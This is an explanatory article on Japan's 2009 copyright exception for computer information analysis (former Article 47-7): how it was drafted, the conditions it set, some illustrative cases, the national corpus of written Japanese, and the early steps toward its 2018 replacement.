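# Japan's 2009 copyright exception for computer information analysis (former Article 47-7)

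## Why computer analysis needed an exception in Japanese copyright law

Former Article 47-7 of Japan's Copyright Act was an exception that let anyone copy works to analyse them statistically by computer. It applied from 1 January 2010 to the end of 2018, when a broader provision, Article 30-4, replaced it. Developers now rely on Article 30-4 when they train AI models. According to *Japan amends its copyright legislation to meet future demands in AI*, a post on the later reform, Japan was the first country to change its copyright law for text and data mining, as this kind of analysis is usually called internationally.

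The demand for an exception came from researchers on language, speech, images and the web. The Copyright Subdivision of the Council for Cultural Affairs (2009), a panel that advises the government, described their work in its January report ("the 2009 report"). Some crawled the open web and archived the pages. Others digitised documents to build a corpus, a large electronic collection of text for looking up how words and sentences fit together, and others recorded television programmes to improve speech recognition and subtitling. Engineers from the broadcaster NHK and others told the panel's legal committee in 2008 that recognition software now mostly worked by picking the most likely match from a database its developers had built in advance. Larger databases gave better results, so these researchers had good reason to copy as many works as they could, even though copyright law controls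 copying.

### A closed list of exceptions

Japanese copyright consists of specific rights, listed in Articles 21 to 28 of the Copyright Act. In the official English version on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, the author's exclusive rights include reproducing a work, performing or reciting it publicly, transmitting it to the public, distributing or renting out copies, and translating it or otherwise adapting it into a new version (Article 27). The list does not include reading, or watching or listening in private, so a person can read a newspaper without anyone's permission.

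Anyone who does something on the list needs permission unless an exception applies. An exception, which Japanese law calls a limitation of rights, is a statutory rule that allows a use without the rights holder's consent. In 2009 the exceptions included private copying, quotation, school textbooks, examination questions, Braille and court proceedings. *Copyright System in Japan*, a guide from the Copyright Research and Information Center (CRIC), explains that exceptions exist to balance copyright against other public interests, such as education and welfare, and that each has strict and detailed conditions to protect rights holders.

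The list was also closed, as the Act had no general clause that let a court excuse a use just because it did no harm. In the 2009 report, the Copyright Subdivision quoted an expert panel of the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, which had said that a use that fits none of the provisions is formally illegal even if it does not unreasonably hurt the rights holder. In the United States, section 107 of the Copyright Act contains a general defence called fair use, which can cover uses that the legislature never listed. To decide whether a use is fair, a court weighs its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took and the effect on the work's market.

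When a new technology involves copying, lawyers in Japan therefore have to find an existing exception that covers it. If none does, the legislature has to write one.

### How machine reading became copying

A linguist who wants to know how often two words appear together in newspaper articles could read a thousand articles and keep a tally. This would take weeks, but it wouldn't infringe copyright, because the listed rights don't cover reading and a tally of word pairs contains none of the journalists' expression.

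If the linguist uses a computer for the same count, someone first has to scan or download all thousand articles and save them to a disk, because the computer can only count words in articles stored as data. The definition of reproduction in Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970) covers "reproducing a work in a physical form", whether by printing, photography, recording or any other means, and this includes saving a file to a disk. The linguist therefore needs permission, in principle, for each of the thousand reproductions, even though the tally is the same as before.

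The Copyright Subdivision described the problem roughly as follows. Researchers who analyse works by computer want to locate particular parts or extract ideas and background information, not take in the expression. A person who did the same would only be viewing the works. A computer must store the works as an intermediate step, and that step alone makes the activity a use that copyright covers.

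In 2006 the Subdivision had excluded momentary, transitional storage, such as data passing through a processor, from the concept of reproduction, but longer-lasting storage could still count. The boundary was unclear even for a computer's working memory. The Subdivision listed storage there as a form of reproduction, although the Tokyo District Court had held in May 2000 that it was not. A corpus was clearly not momentary storage, because researchers keep it on disk and reuse it for one analysis after another. Some of those in the 2009 report also sent theirs to colleagues on DVD.

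Adaptation was a smaller concern. Web researchers told the Subdivision that they also reorganised the material they had collected and summarised their results. A summary that keeps enough of the original's expression is an adaptation under Article 27, so an exception for reproduction alone could have left some of their research open to infringement claims.

The Subdivision's chapter on temporary copies gives a further reason to think that the rule covered copies it was not meant for. The chapter explained that users value reading, watching or hearing a work, but the law cannot practically charge for every such act. It controls copying instead, because each lasting copy makes repeated viewing possible. If this is right, the reason for the rule does not extend to a copy that only a program will process, even though the rule itself does. The argument is somewhat weaker for a corpus than for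 temporary copies, which usually disappear, because a stored article stays readable and somebody may later open it. An exception for analysis therefore also had to deal with copies that people put to some other use.

### Why private copying and implied permission did not help

The most familiar exception, Article 30 on private use, was of little help to a laboratory or a company. It permits copying for personal or family use, or within a similarly limited circle. CRIC notes that copying for business falls outside it whether or not the business makes a profit, so a university's non-profit status made no difference. An engineer analysing song lyrics at work could not rely on the exception, though a hobbyist doing the same analysis at home probably could.

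Japanese copyright law had no exception for research as such, and the neighbouring exceptions were also too narrow for computer analysis. Article 31 let a library give a reader one copy of part of a published work for research, which was too little to build a corpus. Article 35 let teachers and students at non-commercial schools copy works, but only for use in class.

The remaining option was to get permission. Some researchers had contracts, which work well enough when a few identifiable publishers own everything a project needs. The Copyright Subdivision suspected that, for other material, researchers were relying on implied permission, the idea that a rights holder's conduct can amount to consent. This idea has some appeal for the web. A person who puts a page on an open site presumably knows that machines will copy it, since a browser must copy a page to display it.

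How safe was that assumption? The Subdivision examined it most closely in connection with caching, where an intermediate server keeps copies of pages to speed up later requests, and found three difficulties:

- Nobody can obtain advance permission from the owners of everything on servers around the world.
- Where someone has posted a work unlawfully, its owner has consented to nothing, so there is no permission to infer.
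- A court might refuse to enforce a claim against such an everyday practice as an abuse of rights, but this possibility does not make the practice lawful in advance.

All three seem to apply equally to a program that crawls the web for a corpus. Consent seems even harder to infer for books and broadcasts, since it is difficult to see how merely selling a printed book suggests that the publisher consents to scanning it.

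It is less clear how much harm the uncertainty was doing. On caching, the Subdivision thought it unlikely that real trouble had already arisen, and based its argument on legal certainty. Its chapter on research gives no example of a rights holder suing a researcher. The complaint about search engines was more concrete. The government's summary of the 2009 amendment, *著作権法の一部を改正する法律の概要* ("Overview of the Act Partially Amending the Copyright Act"), records the criticism that companies could not place search servers in Japan because of the copyright risk. For analysis, the main argument for legislating was that people should not have to build a field of research on a practice that was formally illegal.

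### Two constraints on a new exception

Copyright treaties limited the exceptions Japan could adopt, generally requiring them to pass the three-step test. The Copyright Subdivision set out the test as three requirements that must all be met: the exception must be confined to a special, limited case, it must not interfere with the normal exploitation of the work, and it must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's interests.

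Copying for analysis seems to pass this test fairly comfortably for most works. Publishers sell novels to readers, and a researcher who counts the words in a novel takes no readers away. But analysis is the normal exploitation of a database that a company compiles and sells to analysts. Former Article 47-7 therefore excluded database works made for people who carry out information analysis.

The other constraint was that authors are not the only rights holders. Neighbouring rights belong to those who bring works to the public without necessarily creating them: performers, record producers, broadcasters and cable broadcasters. A laboratory that records a television drama for speech research copies the script and the music, which are works. It may also need consent from the actors for recording their performances, from a record company for copying its recording on the soundtrack, and from the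 station for recording its broadcast. An exception that limited only authors' rights would have left the laboratory liable to these other rights holders. The legislature avoided this by extending the new exception to neighbouring rights through Article 102(1), which does the same for many of the Act's other exceptions.

### The 2009 amending act

The exception for computer analysis was part of a large legislative package. On 19 June 2007 the Cabinet had adopted an economic programme that promised a legal framework for distributing digital content within two years. The government promulgated the resulting statute, Act No. 53 of 2009, on 19 June 2009. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2010, and the provisions on an electronic copyright register took effect later.

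The 2009 amendment changed 38 articles of the Copyright Act, according to *著作権法の改正とインターネットについて* ("On the Amendment of the Copyright Act and the Internet"; Akiyama, 2009), a talk by an official of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright law. This made it the largest amendment since the present Act of 1970, which originally had 155 articles. The next largest, in 2002, changed 28.

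One of the package's three aims was to curb illegal distribution. According to a record industry survey cited in the government's overview, people were downloading about 400 million illegal tracks a year to mobile phones, against 330 million legal ones. The amended Act made it an infringement to knowingly advertise pirated goods for sale, or to knowingly download music or video from an illegal source even for private use, though private downloading carried no criminal penalties. Another aim was to improve access for disabled people. For instance, public libraries could become eligible to make audio books for readers with visual impairments, and more organisations could add subtitles or sign language to films.

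Information analysis fell under the remaining aim, making internet-related uses easier. So did Article 47-5, for caching and backup on servers; Article 47-6, for search engines that copy web pages to index them and display results; and Article 47-8, for the temporary copies a computer makes when someone uses a work on it. The same part of the package also allowed sellers to show pictures of artworks in online auctions, let the National Diet Library digitise its holdings before they decayed, and made it easier to use works whose owners nobody could find.

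Akiyama divided these provisions into ordinary limits on copyright, which make room for new services, and what the talk called "non-substantive" ones. The internet works by copying information from machine to machine, which produces many copies that do rights holders no undue harm, so a limit that covers only such copies takes little away from rights holders. Akiyama explained the analysis exception similarly, saying that people who analyse works by computer are not seeking the benefit of the expression itself, so their copying lacks the substance of a use. Article 30-4 later established a much wider rule based on non-enjoyment use, in which nobody reads, views or listens to the work for the thoughts or sentiments it expresses.

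In 2009, though, the legislature only added to the closed list of exceptions. Each kind of technical copying got an article with its own conditions, and the law did not change for uses that matched none of them. Manufacturers who recorded programmes to test new video equipment, a practice that researchers had also raised with the Subdivision, still had no specific exception. Akiyama ended the talk, given five weeks before the new provisions took effect, with a list of remaining issues, the first of which was a general clause on exceptions.

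## Drafting the exception: the choices made in 2008 and 2009

### From old television programmes to research copying

In June 2007, the Cabinet promised a legal framework for digital content in response to a complaint about the cost of licensing, not to help research. Members of the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, which advises the prime minister, had said that much valuable content, such as old television programmes, lay unused because it cost too much to get every rights holder's permission to put it online.

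The Copyright Subdivision read the promise more broadly. It decided that the framework should also include new exceptions for uses on digital networks, and that the government should enact each one as soon as the Subdivision reached a conclusion on it. The package could therefore include an exception for analysis, as long as the exception was ready in time.

The demand for it came from the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs. Its expert panel on copyright in the digital age began work in March 2008 and published an interim report on 29 May, *デジタル・ネット時代における知財制度の在り方について* ("On the Intellectual Property System in the Digital and Network Age"; 2008). The panel asked for legislation on four matters within the fiscal year, which ended in March 2009. Besides search engines, temporary copies in networks and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn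 how it works), it wanted an exception for research and development. It argued roughly as follows:

- There is now so much information that people need software to find and process what they want. The analysis of images, speech, language and web pages has therefore become a basic technology.
- Researchers who build this technology have to store and alter huge amounts of material.
- This is not the normal way to exploit a work and is unlikely to harm rights holders, but it may still count as reproduction or adaptation. The legal risk was discouraging research in public institutes and in industry.
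- American researchers could rely on fair use, and the United Kingdom was considering a wider research exception, so Japan might become less competitive if it did nothing.

The panel gave no cases or figures to show how much research the law had discouraged. Its argument was mostly about analysis, but the exception it recommended would have covered research and development in general.

On 18 June 2008 the Headquarters compiled the Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2008, which included a plan to review the Copyright Act for the internet age (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2008). A slide summary of the draft, *知的財産推進計画２００８（案）の概要* ("Outline of the Draft Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2008"; Aizawa, 2008), lists research among the areas where the Act needed reform. The Copyright Subdivision's legal committee now had to decide what an exception should look like, with about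 nine months of the fiscal year left.

### What researchers told the legal committee

On 25 July 2008, the committee heard from researchers including Kikuo Maekawa, a linguist at the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics, who was building a corpus of 100 million words to represent contemporary written Japanese. Maekawa later described the work of getting permission in *コーパス構築と著作権保護* ("Copyright Protection and Corpus Development"; 2010). About 60 million of the words came from books, and the team had to clear the rights in some 24,000 randomly chosen samples. With help from writers' associations and similar bodies, it wrote to about 4,000 people in advance, but this could settle the rights in only about 3% of the book samples. Four staff members and a group of part-timers then searched for the remaining rights holders through the internet, paid databases and directories.

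By 2010 they had contacted the rights holders for 86% of the book samples. Of these, 69% had agreed, 5% had refused, and the rest had not replied. Maekawa concluded that most people tolerate free academic use, but thought an ordinary company would have given up when it saw how many permissions it needed. When Maekawa gave evidence in 2008, a committee member replied that 5% was not a small proportion. But the quarter who did not reply seem more important than the 5% who refused in deciding whether to have an exception, because licensing doesn't work for people who never reply.

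NHK gave evidence that recognition software improved with larger databases, a result of the move from logical rules to statistical methods. A small collection of licensed works was therefore a poor substitute for a large one.

Researchers described many uses for the copies. The Copyright Subdivision recorded that web archives supported social and linguistic research, and that some of the results went to internet providers to improve dictionaries. Corpora were useful for machine translation and for compiling grammar books, and recorded broadcasts were useful for finding scenes in video. But some of the copying had little to do with computer analysis. Engineers recorded and played back works to test new recording devices, and other researchers screened programmes to study how people watch television. Academics copied papers into databases, usually to read them, which is the use publishers sell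 them for.

### All research or only information analysis

The committee began by considering research of every kind, but soon had trouble with the breadth of the term, which covers university scholarship, product development in companies and private individuals' projects. Some members thought such a broad exception would need abstract conditions that courts would have to apply case by case. Rights holders had told the committee that they could accept an exception for some uses, such as using works that engineers need to develop and test technology, but that the committee should first clarify which research it meant.

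Some members supported a general research exception, pointing out that the Act already had an exception for teaching and that universities can't easily separate teaching from research. But medical publishers produce books specifically for researchers, so free copying for research could damage their main market. The committee discussed limiting the exception to non-commercial research, as several European laws did, and making commercial bodies pay compensation, but did not agree on either.

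The committee considered several criteria for deciding which research to exempt, including its public benefit, whether researchers used a work's expression or only its ideas, and how difficult it was to get permission. According to the Copyright Subdivision, many members favoured an exception for research on information-analysis technology because they could agree on it before the Strategic Program's deadline. Most members also thought some other research deserved an exception, but they left this for later study.

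In November 2008 the expert panel recommended a general exception similar to fair use, which was another reason to wait. The Subdivision was unsure what a separate exception for all research would add if its conditions had to be as open as those of a general exception.

Some members objected to the narrow option because they thought it wrong to allow copying for one technology but forbid it for other research. They noted that researchers in other fields may also extract only information and ideas. Whether they were right depends on why analysis deserved an exception.

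### Public benefit or the absence of real use

The Copyright Subdivision gave two justifications for the exception. It said that analysis technology had become part of the foundation of a networked society, so research on it served the public. It also said that copying a work as an intermediate step in analysis is not, in substance, using the work.

If the exception rests on public benefit, the legislature can reasonably favour a technology it considers especially valuable. The argument about real use is harder to confine to one technology. An engineer who records a film to check a new recorder's picture quality is not watching it for the story, so the same reasoning seems to cover that copy too. The dissenting members appear to have been right on this point, and the main reason for leaving the engineer out was the deadline.

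The argument that analysis involves no real use of a work nevertheless became the official one. In May 2008 the expert panel had said only that copying for research differs from the normal exploitation of a work. In November 2009 Akiyama, the official from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, justified the analysis exception entirely by the lack of real use, which Akiyama described in terms of enjoyment (享受, *kyōju*). Akiyama mentioned social value when explaining the exception for search engines, but not for this one.

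The present Article 30-4 is based on the same word. A comparison by the Software Information Center (SOFTIC) of the old and new wording shows that the article allows uses whose purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in a work.

### Commercial users, databases and crawlers

The choice of justification also affected the conditions. The Copyright Subdivision relied on public benefit when it considered commercial users. It saw no need to exclude businesses, because the planned exception for search engines rested on similar grounds and did not exclude them. Other conditions could deal with any harm that commercial analysis threatened to rights holders. The argument about real use leads to the same result, since a program does not enjoy the novel it analyzes, whether a company or a university runs it.

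The case for protecting databases already on sale was clearer. Some members thought that even if analysis served the public, an exception was unnecessary where researchers could get a database by contract. The Subdivision agreed that the exception should not apply where a business already sold the databases that researchers needed. It also wanted to exclude other uses that would harm rights holders, given the kind of work and how the researcher used it.

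The Subdivision borrowed its approach to websites from the work on search engines, for which a working team had prepared *検索エンジンの法制上の課題について* ("Legal Issues Concerning Search Engines"; 2008). Website owners can use a standard protocol to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. The planned search-engine exception would not apply to pages whose owners had done this, and the Subdivision thought rights holders needed similar protection against crawlers that collect material for analysis.

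It also wanted to stop researchers from passing copies to people outside the research, because the exception was for intermediate copies and a copy that somebody gives away is no longer just an intermediate step. This left open whether a business that builds databases for researchers could rely on the exception. One suggestion was that it could do so only if the people building the database were themselves engaged in research and development.

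### The publishers' submission

The committee published its interim conclusions in October 2008 and invited comments. The Japan Book Publishers Association (2008) replied on 10 November with *法制問題小委員会平成20年度・中間まとめに対する意見* ("Opinion on the Legal Committee's 2008 Interim Report"). It argued that authors write academic works for people to read in research and use to develop new systems and products, so a researcher who copies such a work directly is using it for its original purpose. In the association's view, an exception for this copying would interfere with the work's normal exploitation, which the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, did not allow. The association added that the research being in the public interest would not change this, because the Convention has no public-interest test.

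This argument is strong against a general research exception, especially where academics copy papers to read them, but much weaker against computer analysis, which does not take readers away. The association more or less accepted this, saying it would not oppose an exception for lawfully obtained works that researchers used as "material" or "samples", where the aim was not to enjoy the works. It was already using the language of enjoyment a year before Akiyama's talk.

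The association attached conditions to this concession. It wanted researchers to get permission if they made the works public along with their results, or if the research led to a commercial product. It also opposed an exception for research whose results would compete with the content of a work, even if they contained no part of that work. Since nobody can reliably predict at the start of a project what products it will lead to, the association asked for a proviso excluding any use that unreasonably harmed rights holders.

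### How the enacted text differed from the report

Former Article 47-7 followed the 2009 report closely on some points. According to Akiyama's slides, the exception placed no limit on who could copy, so businesses could rely on it, but it did not let them supply the copies to outsiders.

The Copyright Subdivision had proposed an exception for research on information analysis, but the statute dropped the references to research and development and required only that the purpose be information analysis. A company that analysed thousands of product reviews to advise a client could therefore rely on the exception without claiming to do research. This change is easy to miss because the government's overview of the act still referred to copying for "information analysis research".

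Former Article 47-7 also had no provision on crawler refusals. This is surprising because Article 47-6, the search-engine exception in the same act, had conditions that former Article 47-7 lacked. According to Akiyama, Article 47-6 applied only to operators who followed standards set by Cabinet Order, and it generally excluded pages behind a password.

The statute also left out the broader protection against harm. The Subdivision had wanted to exclude harmful uses in general, and the publishers had asked for a proviso to that effect, but the statute's only exclusion was for databases made for analysts. It did not adopt the publishers' proposed rule on competing products either.

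Akiyama's slides go through the article's conditions but give no reason for any of these changes. The first was plausibly made because a definition based on what the computer does avoids the question of what counts as research, which the committee had struggled with. The omission of crawler refusals is harder to explain. The working team noted that search engines help website owners by making their pages easier to find. A crawler that only collects material for analysis does not offer this benefit, so owners would seem to have more reason to refuse it. On the other hand, a search engine shows parts of their pages to the public, while an analyst who keeps to the exception does not show them to anyone.

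The outcome was disappointing for researchers who wanted to share their data. Maekawa had asked the committee to allow data sharing as well as the collection and storage of web pages. According to Maekawa, the draft at the public comment stage still contained wording that seemed to permit releasing data for academic purposes. Maekawa did not know why it was later removed.

### Whether Japan's exception was the first of its kind

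The Copyright Subdivision compared its plans with the laws of five countries, none of which had a provision specifically for analysing large amounts of material by computer:

- Germany allowed people to make a small number of copies for their own academic use, where this was necessary. They could also share small parts of published works with a defined group for non-commercial research, in return for a payment through a collecting society.
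- The United Kingdom allowed fair dealing, a limited form of free use, for non-commercial research, normally with an acknowledgement of the source.
- Canada allowed fair dealing for research or private study, in a provision of a single sentence.
- Australia had a similar rule with a list of factors to consider, such as whether the researcher could get the work within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price. A separate provision covered copies that arise when someone runs a program to study how it works.
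- The United States had fair use, and its statute gives research as one example of a purpose that may qualify.

Japan therefore seems to have been the first country to legislate for text and data mining, as is commonly claimed, if that means an exception written specifically for computer analysis. However, the evidence covers only five countries. The United Kingdom added an exception for text and data analysis in non-commercial research in 2014, and the European Union adopted its text and data mining provisions in 2019.

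Fair use could already cover copying for computer information analysis in the United States, depending on the facts of each case, so Japan may not have been the first country where such copying could be lawful. The expert panel had called for legislation in 2008 partly because American researchers had this advantage.

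## Judging whether a use was permitted: the tests in order

Former Article 47-7 combined a permission with one proviso. In the official English version on Japanese Law Translation, anyone could record a work onto a recording medium or adapt it, to the extent necessary, if the purpose was "data analysis" by computer (the translation's term for information analysis). The proviso withheld this permission for databases that somebody had compiled for analysts. A person who wanted to rely on the article had to work through six questions:

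1. Was the purpose information analysis by computer?
2. Did the analysis draw on many works or a large amount of data?
3. Was the analysis statistical?
4. Did the person only record or adapt the works?
5. Did the copying stay within the necessary extent?
6. Was the source a database work made for analysts?

The exception applied if the answer was yes to everything except the question about databases.

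### Statistical analysis of large amounts of data

The copy had to be made for analysis "by means of a computer". A company that scanned magazines so that its staff could read them on screen was not analysing them, so it needed permission. Copying for analysis by hand did not qualify either.

The Act required a large amount of data but specified no minimum. Collecting many works was one way to meet this requirement. The translation, "a large number of works or a large volume of data", reads as two separate alternatives, but the Japanese text links them with *sono ta no*, which drafters use when the first item is an example of the second. A corpus of 100 million words obviously qualified, but the lower limit is unclear.

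The two versions also differ on what counts as analysis. The translation lists "extraction, comparison, classification, or other statistical analysis", which makes extraction one kind of statistical analysis. In the Japanese text, the analyst extracts information about the language, sounds, images or other elements in the data, and then compares it, classifies it or analyses it statistically in some other way. On this reading, extraction alone was not enough, so a program that copied web pages only to pull out telephone numbers would probably have failed the test.

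The word "statistical" probably did not require much mathematics, since comparison and classification were examples of it. The word matters most for machine learning, where a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model reproduces patterns found across many examples, which seems statistical in the ordinary sense. *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, an article the Japanese law firm STORIA published shortly before the 2018 reform took effect, described this reading as the majority opinion and applied it to deep learning too. But STORIA added that the reform made the point clearer, which suggests there had been some room for argument.

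### Recording, adaptation and the necessary extent

Former Article 47-7 allowed "recording" onto a recording medium, whereas many other exceptions allow "reproduction", a broader term. Akiyama explained that the same phrase in the new National Diet Library provision meant only digitisation. If it had the same meaning here, an analyst could scan a book but not photocopy it.

The permission to adapt let analysts rearrange, shorten or reformat what they had collected, but it may not have covered translation. The article used the word *hon'an*, which is only one of the acts covered by the adaptation right in Article 27, alongside translation, musical arrangement and transformation. Article 43, which allows adaptation under several other exceptions, names translation separately wherever it permits it. A company that machine-translated foreign product reviews before analysing them may therefore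 have gone beyond the wording, although it is hard to think of a reason for such a limit.

The necessary-extent condition presumably limited both how much someone could copy and how many copies they could make. A study of word frequencies might need whole novels, but a study of speech in a television programme might not need the pictures.

This condition applied only when a copy was made. Article 47-5, the exception for caching and backup, required server operators to stop keeping copies once they no longer needed them, and Article 49 treated a breach as a new reproduction. Former Article 47-7 had no equivalent duty, so a laboratory could apparently keep its corpus after one analysis and use it for the next.

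### The database carve-out

The proviso excluded from the exception "database works compiled for use by persons who carry out data analyses". It was not limited to databases that were sold, so it also applied to a corpus that a university gave free to linguists. It did not apply to a newspaper archive built for readers, even though analysts might find the archive just as useful.

It is less clear whether the carve-out covered a corpus that a company had built only for its own analysis. It could have, because the statute referred to the purpose for which a database was made. But Akiyama's slides described the excluded databases as ones created and offered for information analysis, which would not include a corpus that nobody else could obtain.

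The carve-out also covered only database *works*. A database is a collection of articles, figures or other data arranged systematically so that a computer can search it. Under Article 12-2, copyright protects a database as a work only if the selection of information or the systematic structure is creative. A company might spend a great deal on digitising every issue of a newspaper and storing the articles by date without making any creative choice. It would then have no copyright in the database, and the carve-out would not apply.

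### Conditions that the article did not contain

Other exceptions in the same Act had several conditions that were missing from former Article 47-7:

- **Non-commercial use.** STORIA advised that firms could rely on the article to develop models for sale.
- **Publication.** The exceptions for quotation, classroom copying and examinations covered only works that had already been made public. This one covered any work, including an unpublished letter.
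- **A lawful source.** The new limit on private downloading from illegal sources did not apply to analysts. Search engines also had to stop transmitting copies of pages that they knew to be infringing, but former Article 47-7 contained no such rule.
- **Payment.** Textbook publishers and commercial examiners had to compensate rights holders, but analysts did not.
- **Naming the source.** Article 48 listed the exceptions that required an acknowledgement, and former Article 47-7 was not among them.

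Article 102(1) limited neighbouring rights in the same way. The exception did not affect moral rights, which are an author's rights to decide whether to make a work public, to be named as its author and to object to changes. Analysis will rarely infringe them, because the rights over publication and naming concern what reaches the public, and Article 20 allows changes that are unavoidable given the purpose of the use. But an analyst who published passages from an unpublished diary could infringe the author's right to keep it private.

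### What could happen to the copies afterwards

An analyst could use the copies only for analysis. Under Article 49, anyone who used a copy to exploit the work for another purpose was treated as having reproduced the work again, and so needed permission or a different exception. If the copy was of an adapted version, that person was treated as having adapted the original work again.

The rule for analysis copies was stricter than the rule for private copies. Someone who had copied a work for private use became liable under Article 49 only if they distributed the copy or used it to present the work to the public. With an analysis copy, any exploitation for another purpose led to liability, and Akiyama explained that this included viewing and listening.

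Analysts also could not distribute their copies to the public. Article 47-9 allowed people to transfer copies made under many other exceptions, such as quotation, but did not list former Article 47-7. (Article 47-9 later became Article 47-10, because the 2012 amendment gave its number to a new rule on information processing, which appears in the government's summary of that amendment.) Selling a corpus to the public therefore infringed the transfer right. Putting it online infringed the right of public transmission, since the exception covered only recording and adaptation.

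Anyone could publish or sell the results of an analysis that contained no protected expression, such as a table of word frequencies. A report that reprinted long extracts, or a summary that kept an author's expression, was different because it gave readers part of the work itself. Article 47-6 let search engines show copied material alongside links, but former Article 47-7 gave analysts no similar permission.

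### Five illustrative cases

The following cases are invented, and the answers apply the law as it stood in 2010.

Suppose a firm crawled one million web pages to train a translation model. This was permitted because the firm was recording "a large number of works" for analysis by computer, even if it hoped to make money or some pages contained pirated text. The main doubt is whether training was "statistical", and most lawyers apparently thought it was. The firm had to watch for any corpus that somebody had put online for analysts, since its crawler might collect one and the carve-out could apply to it.

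The firm then gives the crawled text to a partner on a disc. If the partner wants to read the pages, the answer is clearly no. If the partner also wants to train a model, the answer is doubtful:

- The right in Article 26-2 covers transfers to "the public", which under Article 2(5) includes a specific group if it has many members. One identified company is normally neither the public at large nor a large group, so handing over the disc might not infringe this right. Former Article 47-7 also did not expressly require the person who made the copy to carry out the analysis.
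- Akiyama's slides, however, ruled out supplying copies to outsiders. STORIA thought that one business had to carry out every step from collecting the data to training the model, and that members of a consortium could not share a dataset. It accepted that a transfer to "a specific third person" might be lawful, but said that there was no clear view of who counted and that precedent had interpreted the term extremely narrowly.

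A cautious firm would have asked the partner to crawl the pages itself, even though this produced the same copies at greater cost. Sharing the data is easier to justify under the present law, because 2019 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs treats supplying training data to other AI developers as a non-enjoyment use.

The exception did not permit the firm to copy a corpus that a publisher sold to analysts if the corpus was a database work, because the publisher had compiled it "for use by persons who carry out data analyses". It is less certain whether the firm could copy only a few articles from it. Copyright in a database protects its creative selection or structure, and a few articles may reproduce neither. The articles are also works in their own right, and the proviso did not mention individual works inside a database.

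It is unclear whether the exception covers a scholar who scans one novel and has a computer count its words, because the exception requires "a large volume of data". A novel is only one work, but it may contain 100,000 words, which is enough for useful statistics. But if that counted as a large volume, almost any book would qualify, and the requirement would exclude very little. The scholar would be much safer comparing the novel with several hundred others, for instance to investigate who wrote it, because the scan would then be part of a large collection.

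Finally, staff at a laboratory may watch television programmes that it has stored for speech research. If they watch for entertainment or to follow the news, they are using the copies "for a purpose other than" analysis, and Article 49 treats this as a new reproduction. The wording leaves a small doubt, because the Japanese provision refers to *riyō*, which in copyright law usually means acts that copyright controls, and private viewing is not one of them. Akiyama's explanation that the rule included viewing is strong evidence against this narrow reading, but it did not bind a court. Watching a clip to correct the transcript that the software will learn from should be treated differently, since this is still part of the analysis.

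### The national corpus of written Japanese

Maekawa's team began work on its corpus in 2006, before the exception existed, and took some of its random samples from books in Tokyo's public libraries. It asked experts whether it could treat the samples as quotations, which would not have required permission, but eventually decided that a state institution should ask the rights holders for permission.

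Random selection made the corpus more representative, but it also made the rights much harder to clear because the team could not choose authors who were easy to find. Publishers were often little help. After a privacy law came fully into force in 2005, large publishers had to ask authors before passing on their addresses, and few were willing to do so for several hundred samples.

The team did better with books than with magazines:

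| | Books | Magazines |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 24,050 | 2,350 |
| Rights holder contacted | 86% | 57% |
| Agreed, of those contacted | 69% | 61% |
| Refused, of those contacted | 5% | 7% |

These figures imply that the team had permission for about 59% of all book samples and 35% of magazine samples. Maekawa suggested that companies, which own the rights in many magazines, make more cautious decisions than individuals. Some authors refused because they wanted to revise old writing or objected to the use of an extract instead of the whole work. Others refused because they disliked how a staff member had spoken on the telephone. Maekawa put the consent rate at 85% among people who gave a definite answer, but the book figures above imply 93%.

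With six months left, Maekawa expected to end up with permission for slightly over 60% of the samples. If a work's owner could not be found or did not reply, the official procedure was to apply to the Commissioner of the Agency for Cultural Affairs for a compulsory licence. Maekawa welcomed a change in the 2009 amendment that let applicants start using a work before the decision if they paid a deposit. But the Agency set the deposit only after someone applied, so a project with thousands of such samples could not budget for it.

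Maekawa was fairly positive about the amendment because researchers could now store web text on a server, analyse it and publish the results with much less worry. Maekawa credited this change to the search-engine exception and did not mention the analysis exception, former Article 47-7. This is odd, because the analysis exception fitted a linguistics laboratory much better than the search-engine exception, which covered businesses that provide search results to the public. If Maekawa, a witness who had asked the legal committee for such a rule, did not identify it, many other researchers probably did not know about it either.

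The exception would not have spared the team most of its work. It would have let them copy the books and analyse them internally, but they wanted to give other researchers access to the texts. Maekawa thought the law was unclear on whether collected data could be released. The omission from Article 47-9 and Akiyama's explanation suggest that a public release without permission was unlawful. The team could release 10 million words from Yahoo! Japan's question-and-answer site and another 10 million from its blogs because the company helped to resolve the copyright issues. Maekawa concluded that Japan would eventually need a fair use clause.

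### Legal advice and court decisions

By the late 2010s, lawyers were recommending the exception to AI developers. STORIA called it the "savior" of machine learning in Japan and quoted Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, who had described Japan as a "paradise for machine learning". STORIA also reported that seminar participants were always very surprised to hear about the exception. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the exception was still not widely known several years after it took effect.

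Clients often asked STORIA whether the exception protected them if the rights holder or the server was foreign. STORIA answered that copyright follows the law of the place where the use occurs, so a developer training a model in Japan could rely on the exception even for works owned by an American company. Japanese law almost certainly applied when both the developer and the server were in Japan. If they were in different countries, it was difficult to say which country's law governed the copying.

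No reported court decision appears to have applied former Article 47-7, and STORIA cites none. Courts therefore seem never to have settled the doubts about single works, shared datasets or the meaning of "statistical". The lack of litigation could mean that analysis did rights holders little harm, but they would also have had difficulty detecting copies that stayed inside a laboratory. Two government reports in 2017 nevertheless recognised the need to address the restriction on sharing datasets.

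## Replacing the exception: what changed in 2018 and why

### The 2012 amendment

In 2009 the government returned to the idea of a general clause. Its Intellectual Property Strategic Program for that year called for a "Japanese version of fair use", with a conclusion by the end of the fiscal year. The Copyright Subdivision did not report until January 2011, and it recommended something narrower. According to the Agency for Cultural Affairs' 2019 guidance, it had sorted the uses people wanted into three categories, all formally infringing but not particularly harmful to rights holders:

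- Category A was incidental use, such as a painting in the background of a photograph.
- Category B was use on the way to a lawful use, such as copying a drawing into an internal proposal before asking for a licence.
- Category C was use in which nobody enjoys the work's expression.

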